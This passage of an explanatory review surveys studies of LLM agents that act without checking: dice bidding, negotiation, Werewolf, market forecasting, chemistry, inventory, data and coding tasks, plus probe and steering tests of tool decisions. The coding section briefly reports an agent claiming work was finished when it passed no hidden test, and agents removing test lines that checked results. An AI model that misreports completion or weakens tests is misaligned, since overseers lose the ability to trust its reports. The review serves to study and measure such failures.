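Some mistakes remained after both corrections. Models sometimes calculated every expected profit, ranked the right bid first, and then chose another. Wrong choices tended toward the highest bid on the menu, which made up 40–48% of wrong answers from the DeepSeek and Qwen models at 768 tokens, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Khaleti and colleagues shuffled the menus, so the position of the highest bid can't explain this. The models may have favored the bid most likely to win, even though it left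 them less profit. Arithmetic was seldom the problem, except for Granite, where it caused 22–45% of the loss.

These mistakes are fairly easy to detect, because the model has usually written down the numbers that contradict its bid. Khaleti and colleagues wrote a program that extracts those numbers and flags any bid that is inconsistent with them. When they replaced the flagged bids with the calculator's, the share of the gap recovered at 768 tokens rose from 42–85% to 84–100%, depending on the model. The program worked about as well on a second set of menus, from a simulated advertising market.

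The study always supplied the odds, so it can't show how much supplying them helped. It also doesn't show whether larger models tend to favor the highest bid.

Probabilities are harder to use when no simple formula turns them into an action. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called TERMS-Bench, in which models haggle over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The model can't see the simulated party's price limit, its urgency, or whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could calculate the exact probability of each hidden trait given what had happened so far, as well as a near-optimal reference strategy.

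They tested some of the models in three versions: with only the offers and messages to go on, with the exact probabilities supplied every round, and with the hidden traits revealed outright. The gap between the ordinary version and the reference strategy then splits in much the same way as the loss in the dice example:

| Model | Closed by the correct probabilities | Closed by then revealing the traits | Left over |
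|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

(Each row adds up to 100%, and the −31%, 0% and 8% come from subtraction. The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.7 means that it beat the reference strategy, which is only approximate, once it knew the traits.)

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct probabilities and hardly better when told the traits outright, so its main problem was failing to act well on the information it had. The other three models gained far more from being told the traits than from being given the probabilities. Some of that gap is expected, because any negotiator would rather know the other side's limit than have odds on it. The middle column therefore overstates how badly the models used the probabilities.

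It seems unlikely that the models had already worked out the probabilities, though that would also explain a small gain from supplying them. Zhang and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs about the hidden traits as the negotiation went on, and every leading model's beliefs stayed as inaccurate as at the start or got worse.

More informative messages didn't help either. All 13 models in the main test got a smaller share of the available gains when the other side's wording gave real clues to its stance than when it gave none. The drop ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 on a scale where 1 is the whole amount at stake. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

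### Better results without following the numbers

Supplying agents with beliefs can coincide with better results even when the agents rarely seem to act on those beliefs. In the party game Werewolf, a secret group of werewolves kills a player each night, and all survivors vote each day on whom to eliminate. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran nine-player games with the model deepseek-chat in every seat. Software estimated the other players' roles from their claims, their votes and anything else the agent was entitled to know. In some games, the software added a summary of these estimates, such as the top suspects, to the agent's prompt. The estimates came from hand-written rules, so they were not the correct odds.

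The good side won 20.5% of 200 games without the estimates and 39.0% of 200 matched games with them. But the agents' actions matched the top suspect in their prompt only about 21% of the time.

The 21% is weaker evidence that agents ignored the estimates than it seems, partly because it combines both sides. Werewolves know who their teammates are, so their top suspect was usually a teammate, whom they had reason to spare. When only the werewolves had the estimates, the match was 9%, and when only the good side had them, it was 37%. In the good-side-only games, the top suspect was a werewolf only 49% of the time, compared with roughly 38% for a random pick, so it was sensible for an agent to weigh other evidence too. The figure also counts only exact matches. An agent that used the list to narrow its choice to two players and then voted for the second would count as not following it.

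The improvement in the win rate is hard to explain too. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it had the estimates, but 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. If the estimates worked by helping good players find werewolves, the first figure should have been higher than the second. With 150 games of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open, and point out that the prompt without estimates kept the surrounding instructions about beliefs, which might have affected play.

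The evidence is clearer for one action that can't be undone. The witch, a role on the good side, can poison another player. Without the estimates, witches used poison in 29 of the 200 games, killing one of their own side 22 times and a werewolf 7 times. With the estimates, they used it in 11 games, killing one of their own side 4 times and a werewolf 7 times. The numbers are small, but bad uses fell and good ones didn't, which is what a tester would hope to see when an agent has better information before it acts.

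In a separate comparison with 80 games per version, a prompt that told agents more forcefully to follow the estimates raised the match with them only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36.2% of the games with that prompt and 41.2% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the leading suspects were often nearly tied, so the estimates gave agents no clear choice to follow.

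### Invented numbers

Supplied numbers can also make an agent more willing to act even when they don't help it predict the outcome. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, call a web search that returned nothing about the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% with two prices added, and 54.0% with a full panel of the indicators that traders use. The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel was for a different asset.

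Aggarwal counts every answer as a mistake, even "50%". If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so most of the answers were slight leanings. The panel changed what the models did much more than it changed their stated probabilities, which were on average 4.7 points away from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 points away with the panel. Even so, these leanings made the forecasts with the full panel less accurate than saying 50% every time.

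In a separate experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced the numbers in the panel with figures for the same asset from another date:

| What the models saw | Share answered |
|---|---|
| A short panel with real prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| A full panel with real numbers | 37.6% |
| A full panel with six false indicators | 38.3% |
| A full panel with every number false | 36.8% |

The 24.5% is the rate with a short panel, although Aggarwal describes it as the rate with no panel, so the table shows the effect of adding more indicators. That effect came mostly from three Claude models. Their combined rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with the full one, whether the full panel's numbers were real or entirely false. Four of the other models never answered, and three answered nearly every time.

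The real indicators couldn't predict the price either, so the models had no good panel to prefer, and this result doesn't show that they can't tell good numbers from bad ones. They could also read the panels. In a related test, they were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

The panel changed how willing the models were to answer, and the effect depended on the panel's size. In another test, with seven models and questions about cryptocurrency prices, the share of questions answered rose from zero with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. The equivalent in liar's dice would be an agent that bids more boldly whenever its prompt contains a table of odds, whatever the odds are. To detect this, the tester should compare how often the agent raises the bid in each version, as well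 as how much it loses.

Aggarwal removed most of the effect with a short instruction telling the models to decide first whether the question was predictable. The rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal's weather questions, about whether it would rain on a day ten days ahead, come closest to combining an optional tool with supplied probabilities. The full panel included a probability of rain from weather-forecasting models, and web search was available as before. The language models answered 9.1% of the time with the bare question and 55.7% with the panel. Aggarwal calls this the weakest of the tests because forecasts ten days ahead have some skill. A model that reads a 24% chance of rain and answers "24%" may be using the supplied odds correctly, with no need to search.

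There were no rainfall records to score the answers against. Aggarwal also reports the share of searches only for the full panels, which combine the weather, sports and cryptocurrency questions. That share ranged from zero to 36% depending on the model. Without the same figures for the bare questions, it's impossible to tell whether the rain probability replaced searches the models would otherwise have made.

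## Acting without checking in research, business and coding tasks

A program can calculate the odds of a bid in liar's dice, but not whether a chemist should have run one more test or a programmer should have opened one more file. Instead of using such a program, researchers studying these tasks label the steps of an agent's trace, simulate a business whose hidden problems they control, plant hazards in the agent's data, or count agents' actions in real logs.

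These methods produce rates in different units. Suppose an agent acts blindly on 5% of its decisions, and the decisions are independent. In a task with 5 decisions, the chance of at least one blind action is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 20 decisions, it is 64%. All three numbers describe the same agent, so we can't compare a rate per task with a rate per decision, or even with a rate per task measured on longer tasks.

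### Chemistry agents that didn't use their results

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 scientific reasoning tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. These figures come from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science.

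In one domain, the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution. It can add reagents, filter off solids, measure the pH, run flame tests and look up reference colors, but it has a limited volume of sample. In another, it works out the structure of an unknown molecule by requesting several kinds of spectra. Other tasks involve hidden electrical circuits, simulations of materials and a real atomic force microscope. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than current models.

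Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of traces in which the model wrote out its reasoning between tool calls. Claude first labeled the parts of each message as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, commitment or final answer. Any action that seeks information counts as a test, and therefore as a check. Claude then linked the labeled parts, for instance a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns. Evidence with no link to anything later counts as ignored, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counts as an untested claim.

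In one trace, a tool gave Claude 20 possible structures for a molecular formula, including the correct one. Claude said it would compare the list with its data, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

This is a serious mistake, but it is an ignored result, as in ToolFailBench, rather than blind action. The 53% is not a blind-action rate either, and "without supporting evidence" overstates it. In the paper's example of an untested claim, the agent had some evidence, because it inferred part of a molecule's structure from a spectrum, but it never ran a test to confirm the inference.

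The closest match to blind action is a pattern in which the agent settles on a hypothesis without testing it first. This was much rarer:

| Share of traces with the pattern at least once | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Commitment to an untested hypothesis | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

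Claude ignored evidence in the largest share of traces, but it was also the most likely to change its mind and the least likely to commit too early. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more results to leave unused. A rate per result would show whether it was really more careless. (The paper is also inconsistent about some of these figures. The text of its appendix puts ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and revised beliefs at 4% and 1%.)

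The annotation rules probably inflate the count of ignored evidence. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link can make a result look ignored. It was also told to label every tool output as evidence, including routine output that an agent has no reason to mention again. This may be why ignored evidence was most common in procedural work, at 82% of traces, and least common in tasks that required forming hypotheses, at 60%.

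Three experts reviewed the labels and links Claude had produced for 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. But reviewing existing annotations is a poor way to find links that Claude missed. To measure how often agents ignore results, testers should have people look for links independently, at least in a sample of traces.

### A simulated business with hidden problems

A simulation reduces the need for this kind of judgment, because the tester knows what was happening. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs the company $20.

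Six things can go wrong: demand, suppliers, freight rates, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent sees only weekly signs of their true state, such as waiting times at the port, and these signs may be noisy or misleading. It must write down its reasons before each order, so every run contains 26 statements of what it believed.

Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with a reference policy, a program that receives the same signs. The program keeps a probability for each possible state of each factor and updates it every week by Bayes' rule. It then samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions on each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. The comparison slightly favors the program, because it is given the true odds that a problem will start or end, while the agent has only a description in words.

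At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all the signs and tops up the stock, including orders in transit, to a fixed level every week. Average demand is 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4, and the rule covers four weeks with a safety margin:

Target stock = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

The agent's skill score shows where its total cost falls between the two:

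Skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score below zero means the agent would have done better to ignore the signs.

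Four models played the same 50 simulated histories, which contained 283 episodes of trouble:

| Model | Episodes named | Average delay in naming | Weeks out of stock, when it had named a real problem | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 34% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 26% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | 26% | −0.23 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | 24% | −0.13 |

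The first column is a rate per episode, the third is a rate per week, and the skill score covers a whole run. All four models named most problems almost immediately, but that wasn't enough for two of them to match the simple rule overall.

However, the share of episodes named has no matching false-alarm rate, so a model that listed all six factors as problems every week would name 100% of the episodes with no delay. A blind-action rate reported without a needless-call rate has the same weakness.

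Deb and Krishnan call the third column the knowing-doing rate. Despite its name, it includes weeks when an agent named a problem and acted on it but still ran out of stock. For example, an agent that orders air freight in the week it first notices a shortage will still run out that week, because the goods arrive a week later. Severe problems are also easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. Claude ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it had named a real problem, but in only 19% of the weeks when there was a problem it hadn't named. The other three models had the same pattern.

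Running out of stock is also only one kind of failure. In one run, Claude correctly diagnosed a blocked port but ordered nothing, even with no stock left, because it was counting on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the same blockage. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already on the way, when demand was about 20 a week. An agent that overspends like this rarely runs out, which helps explain why the two models with the worst skill scores don't stand out in the third column.

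These mistakes came after a correct diagnosis, so more checking would probably not have prevented them. The task does have two optional checks that could reveal blind action. The agent can pay $30 for a briefing on the true state of the canal and $25 for an audit of one supplier. Deb and Krishnan note that models differ in how often they buy these checks, but none of the main measures counts the purchases. The reference policy never buys them, so it can't be used to judge when they were worth the money.

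By a rough estimate from the published odds and prices, the $30 briefing pays for itself only on orders of 53 units or more. When ship traffic through the canal first collapses, the odds are 5 to 2 that the closure is real rather than a false alarm. Sending goods around the Cape of Good Hope costs an extra $2 a unit. An agent that would otherwise take the Cape route to be safe can use the briefing to avoid that cost in the 2 cases out of 7 that are false alarms, which saves an average of $0.57 a unit. This ignores delays, changes in freight rates and any benefit to later orders. By this estimate, skipping the briefing before a 20-unit order isn't blind action, but skipping it before an 80-unit order may be.

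### Hazards planted in data

An agent preparing data for analysis can produce a clean-looking table that is wrong because it never questioned an assumption. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, give the example of a file listing the members of the S&P 500 stock index, with all the companies for each date in a single cell, separated by commas. An agent that takes only the first company from each cell would report the returns of one stock as those of the whole index, and its code would run without crashing.

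The DiscRun-Bench test has ten datasets with known hazards, such as mixed units, missing sources, and company lists that leave out firms that failed. Each task has one version that doesn't mention the hazards and others that point to one of them. The test has separate scores for whether the data are right and whether the agent handled the hazard or warned about it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 57% of the hazards when the prompt didn't name them and 76% when it did. Both rates are per hazard, averaged over versions of the tasks, so a single task can give the model several chances to fail.

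The average combines very different miss rates for different hazards. Haiku missed 1 of 19 unit-conversion problems, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of 19. Haiku missed all 18 mismatches between the data's format and the supplied documentation, and Sonnet missed 18 of 19. A tester's choice of hazards could make either model look careful or careless, so the results should list each kind separately.

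DiscRun-Bench measures checking only indirectly, by looking for signs of each hazard in the agent's data or for certain keywords in its written answer. An agent could add a standard warning about units without looking at them, or find and fix a problem but describe it without using the keywords. Only the call log would show whether the agent had inspected the relevant column before converting it.

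Chen and Arifuzzaman also added a planning step before the work and a review step after it. With these steps, Haiku caught 90% of hazards across all versions, up from 74% and above the 85% that Sonnet caught without them. But the added software also accepted answers with a formatting mistake that had spoiled 22 of 147 ordinary Haiku runs. The researchers couldn't measure from the saved output how much of the 16-point increase came from accepting these answers, so the increase may overstate how much more carefully Haiku worked. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, didn't benefit from the extra steps.

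AI companies have also begun to advertise this kind of caution. According to Chen and Arifuzzaman, Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.8 partly as being better at flagging items it was uncertain about for a person to review. Flagging is useful, but when an agent flags an assumption it could easily have checked, the reviewer has to check it instead.

### Unread files in coding logs

The obvious check before editing code is to read the file. A tester can measure the share of edits that an agent makes without a valid earlier read of the same file, excluding files that the agent wrote itself or had in its prompt.

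Total numbers of reads and edits are much easier to get, but they are a poor measure of this rate. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyzes real coding sessions, counts about 64,000 reads and 37,000 edits by Claude. That is 1.7 reads per edit, but Claude may have read one set of files and edited another. Claude also made 159,000 command-line calls, some of which may have displayed files without using the read tool.

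A low ratio of reads to edits isn't necessarily bad either, because one read can be enough for many edits to the same file. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis*, which covers a single project, reports 644 reads and 990 edits. It mentions "File not read yet" errors, which suggests that the software refuses edits to unread files, and only 7 of the 990 edits returned an error of any kind.

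Some harnesses refuse edits to files the agent hasn't read. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects an edit to an existing file unless it has a record that the agent read or wrote the whole file. With that rule, the share of edits made to unread files is zero even if the model often attempts them, so the tester should count rejected attempts instead.

The record of what an agent has read can be wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, in some cases with a file of project rules. At least one agent's software automatically put this file into the context, so a read in the log meant the agent was seeing the file for the second time. For another agent, Codex CLI, the program that processed the logs marked the file as read in every step, including 36 steps in which the file didn't exist.

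In all 288 steps examined in the same study, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before reporting that the work was finished. Each step ends with a final message to the user. But an agent can run tests that don't detect the problem, and elsewhere in the study Codex CLI claimed to have finished when its work passed no hidden test. Agents can also change the tests. The four agents in the study edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected when the task asks for new tests, and removed 101 lines that checked a result.

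*Knowledge as Code* (2026) gets more information from logs by tracing where the contents of an edit came from. It covers 24,957 edits in 7,929 real Claude Code sessions. A program finds where each name or symbol in an edit first appeared in the session. For example, an edit counts as learned by running code if it uses a column name that first appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. It counts as taken from existing code if its contents first appeared when the agent read existing files.

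This method works on every edit and doesn't require a known correct answer, but it can't yet separate blind edits from the rest. This is because its remaining category, prior knowledge, combines what the model remembered from training with what it read through tools other than the command line. The category could therefore include both an edit based on a guess and one based on a file the agent had just opened.

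Comparisons over time can also mislead if an update changes what the logs record. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD posted an analysis of Claude Code session logs on GitHub, reporting that the agent had begun to read much less code before editing and that the model was thinking less. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that a recent update had hidden the model's reasoning from users, so saved transcripts would lack it even though the model was still producing it. He also confirmed that the model had been setting its own thinking time since Claude Opus 4.6 launched on February 9, and that the default effort had dropped to medium on March 3. He didn't address the reported drop in file reads.

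Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced users' complaints to three changes: the new default effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Once a session had been idle for long enough, the bug removed all but the latest block of reasoning from every later request. Anthropic believes the agent kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its actions, which led to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20.

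The January and March logs therefore came from different models at different effort levels, and some sessions were missing part of the reasoning. Any of these changes could have caused a real fall in file reads.

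## Finding out why the agent did not check

A call log can show that an agent bid without using the odds tool, but not why. The reason matters because a better tool description won't help an agent that already understands the tool, and a warning about overconfidence won't help one that already doubts its answer. There are five likely causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
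|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't know the tool would help | Explain what the tool returns and when to use it | Blind actions fall |
| It was overconfident | Compare its confidence with its accuracy without the tool | Confidence is high where accuracy is low |
| It knew it needed the tool and still didn't call it | Have it write, just before acting, whether it needs the tool | It writes "yes" and acts without a call |
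| It had already settled on an action | Interrupt its reasoning at several points and force a choice | The choice stops changing before the reasoning mentions a check |
| It judged the call not worth its cost | Vary the price of a call and the size of the stakes | Calls rise when they are cheaper or the stakes are higher |

The cost test comes last because an agent can weigh the cost of a call sensibly only if it knows what the tool does and how likely its own judgment is to be wrong. Before running the tests, the tester should set aside runs in which the tool was missing or a call failed. Several causes can contribute to the same blind bid, so the tests show which changes would have prevented it rather than identifying a single true cause.

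### Whether the agent knew the tool would help

Suppose the odds tool is named "prob_query" and described as "returns a number between 0 and 1". An agent might not realize the number is the chance that its bid is true. The tester can rewrite the description to explain this and run the same positions again.

Any new text about the tool may also remind the agent of it, so the test needs a control text of the same length that mentions the tool without explaining it. If 150 blind bids fall to 140 with the control text and 60 with the explanation, lack of knowledge accounts for about 80 of the 150.

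An agent is unlikely to be unaware of a tool whose purpose is obvious. Each task in Sun and colleagues' When2Tool comes with a suitable tool, such as a calculator for a sum. With a neutral prompt, each of the six models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy ones, most of which it could have answered unaided. These models clearly knew they had the tools, but an agent with dozens of vaguely described tools might not.

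### Whether it was overconfident

An agent is overconfident if it says it is 90% sure of its odds when it bids without calling the tool, but only half of those odds are right. The tester can then tell the agent its actual accuracy and see whether it calls the tool more often. If the agent already says it is only 50% sure, overconfidence doesn't explain why it skipped the call.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with tool use in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked trivia questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers both by asking the model how confident it was and by reading off the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions with a search tool available. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct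 and told the model to use it only if unsure.

Pal and colleagues scored, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether models searched more often as their confidence fell. They didn't set a confidence level below which a model ought to search, because models can reasonably use different thresholds. Most scores were above zero but well short of +1. Mistral Small scored about zero when confidence was measured by what the model stated, and Llama-3.1-8B scored about zero when it was measured by the probability of "yes".

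Overconfidence alone can't explain scores that low. A model that overstates its confidence on every question should still search most on the questions it is least sure about.

Pal and colleagues found similar mismatches in two other settings. In one, the models gave their beliefs about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet at the market's odds. Each model took the side its stated belief favored in at most 79% of its bets, and the GPT models took the other side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly, since all but Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time in a warm-up with a fair coin. However, only the betting prompt showed the market's odds, so seeing them might have changed a model's belief.

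In the other setting, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model would defend its high-confidence answers and give up the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

Well-calibrated models did not always act consistently. Across all the settings, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged only 0.17. For tool use alone it was 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the measure of confidence, so calibration may matter more for checking than for betting. But with only seven models, even a correlation of 0.69 could be due to chance.

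### Whether it knew and still did not call

The direct test is to have the agent write a line such as "tool needed: yes" or "tool needed: no" just before it acts. A fixed format matters because free text is easy to misread. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how often models playing poker contradicted their stated decisions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 26.4% when a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", but 0.7% when the model wrote its decision on a labeled line. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 22.0% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an option that the model mentioned in passing and then rejected.

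If the same is true of tool calls, an agent that writes "tool needed: yes" will nearly always make the call. Most blind actions would then happen after the agent wrote "tool needed: no", and the mistake would be in how it reached that answer.

Wang looked for this kind of fault by having Haiku write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, then copied out the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, because its hand was of "marginal strength".

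Haiku made 653 errors that Wang could fully analyze. In 218 of them (33%), Haiku's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule, and all but one of these decisions were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8% of the total. This mistake accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

Haiku was probably not ignoring its own beliefs, since the rule it broke came from Wang's prompt. Calling with a 42% chance of winning against several opponents can also be sensible poker. Haiku's caution is less striking than it looks, too, because the only way to break a rule that requires a raise is to do something more cautious.

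A missing call can also be a formatting failure. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The tester should count such runs as failed calls, not as cases of an agent ignoring its own judgment.

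Asking an agent whether it needs a tool can change what it does next, so Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of that need in the models' activations. When2Tool covers three reasons a model might need a tool: a calculation may be too large, the model may not know a fact, or a procedure may be too long to trace reliably. The researchers ran each model without tools and labeled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. They trained a linear probe on 900 tasks, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

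AUROC measures how often a probe ranks a task that needed a tool above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 on new tasks, depending on the model.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the opening words of the model's reply. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, the reply began "I need to use a tool for this question", and otherwise "I can solve this directly without using a tool". The model wrote the rest and could still do the opposite of what the opening said. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The loss of accuracy varied widely between models, with Qwen3-4B losing only 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B nearly 10.

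Using the probe to choose the opening words also gave higher accuracy than using the model's own statement of whether it needed a tool. With Qwen3-4B at about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's statement.

These gains came mostly from cutting unnecessary calls, so they don't show that the method prevents blind action. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence for that, because their probe also identified necessary calls that the models had skipped. Both probes may still partly be detecting how hard a question looks.

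### Whether it had already settled on an action

An agent may choose its bid early and spend the rest of its reasoning justifying it. A tester can check for this by cutting the reasoning off at several points and making the agent choose immediately between bidding and calling the tool. If the agent chooses the same bid at every cutoff, starting a tenth of the way through, and the full reasoning doesn't mention the odds until halfway through, the agent had settled on the bid before considering a check.

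Some models seem to lean toward or away from a tool call before they begin to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes used activations from just before the first word of reasoning, and predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 whether the model would call a tool. But some of the questions came with no suitable tool, which makes the decision easy to predict from the prompt alone.

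They also pushed the activations toward or away from a tool call while the model was running. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The model's reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't. After the push, its reasoning led to a tool call that set the volume to 100.

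Other results put the decision much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can either act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, its probes did about as well as a prediction from the text alone (AUROC 0.63), but at the end their AUROC jumped to 0.976. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were generally harder to predict in advance than those of models without extended reasoning, and that steering its activations changed almost none of them. The timing evidently varies between models and tasks, so a tester has to measure it for the agent being tested.

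In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the interruption test on GPT-OSS-20B. The agent moves through a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They cut off its reasoning at many points and recorded which of the four directions it preferred. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

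Commitment here means the point after which the preferred move never changes again. The preference switched an average of six times before commitment, and the median commitment came about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the announcement of a choice could be located in the text, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier.

Commitment in this sense can be seen only in hindsight, and the agent can still change its mind afterwards. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent's preference switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. An odds result that arrives late in the reasoning might therefore still change a bid, although a probability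 influences the agent less than a sentence naming the right move.

The agent could see the whole grid and had no tool, so the experiment doesn't show that early commitment causes skipped checks. To show this, a tester would need to find that the agent skips fewer checks when the prompt raises the question of checking before any bid.

Comparing repeated runs is a weaker test. Mehta and Datta found that when a model's activations at the fourth step were more alike across runs, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The correlation nearly disappeared once they accounted for how similar the retrieved text was, and there was none on hard questions. An agent may look settled only because it read the same pages in each run. The measure also can't show whether the agent settled too soon.

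### Whether the call was worth its cost

An agent that knows it may be wrong can still decide that a check costs too much. In the earlier example with two equally likely odds, the check was worth 0.098 at a stake of 1. The tester can charge 0.05 per tool call in some games and 0.15 in others. An agent that weighs costs well should call the tool at the lower price and skip it at the higher one. If the stake rises to 10, the check is worth 0.98, so the agent should call the tool at both prices.

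An agent that skips the call only when the price is 0.15 and the stake is 1 isn't acting blindly, because the check wasn't worth the price. An agent that skips the call whatever the price and stake probably has some other reason. Agents may also assume constraints that nobody has stated, such as a limit on turns or an impatient user. The tester can check for this by telling the agent that calls are free and there is no hurry.

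Sun and colleagues found that models use tools less when told that tools are expensive. A prompt that said this and asked the models to use tools sparingly cut calls by an average of 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones, so the models gave up many calls they needed. The prompt named no price, so we can't tell whether the savings were worth the lost accuracy. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

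This doesn't show that the models had already been skipping calls because of their cost. To find out, the tester needs to make calls cheaper and see whether the models then make the ones they had been skipping.

### Whether the stated belief was the one in use

Suppose an agent says in one conversation that "at least four fours" has a 20% chance of being true, and in another it makes that bid as though the chance were 60%. It may have failed to act on its belief, or it may have made a new estimate when it bid, in which case the 20% played no part in the decision. Pal and colleagues think both explanations are plausible, and suggest that a model may have no fixed confidence.

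A model's stated belief and its bet are likely to disagree sometimes even without a real gap between them. If each is "yes" in 80% of runs, independently, they will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of runs. The tester should therefore ask the model each question several times and measure how often its answers to the same question differ.

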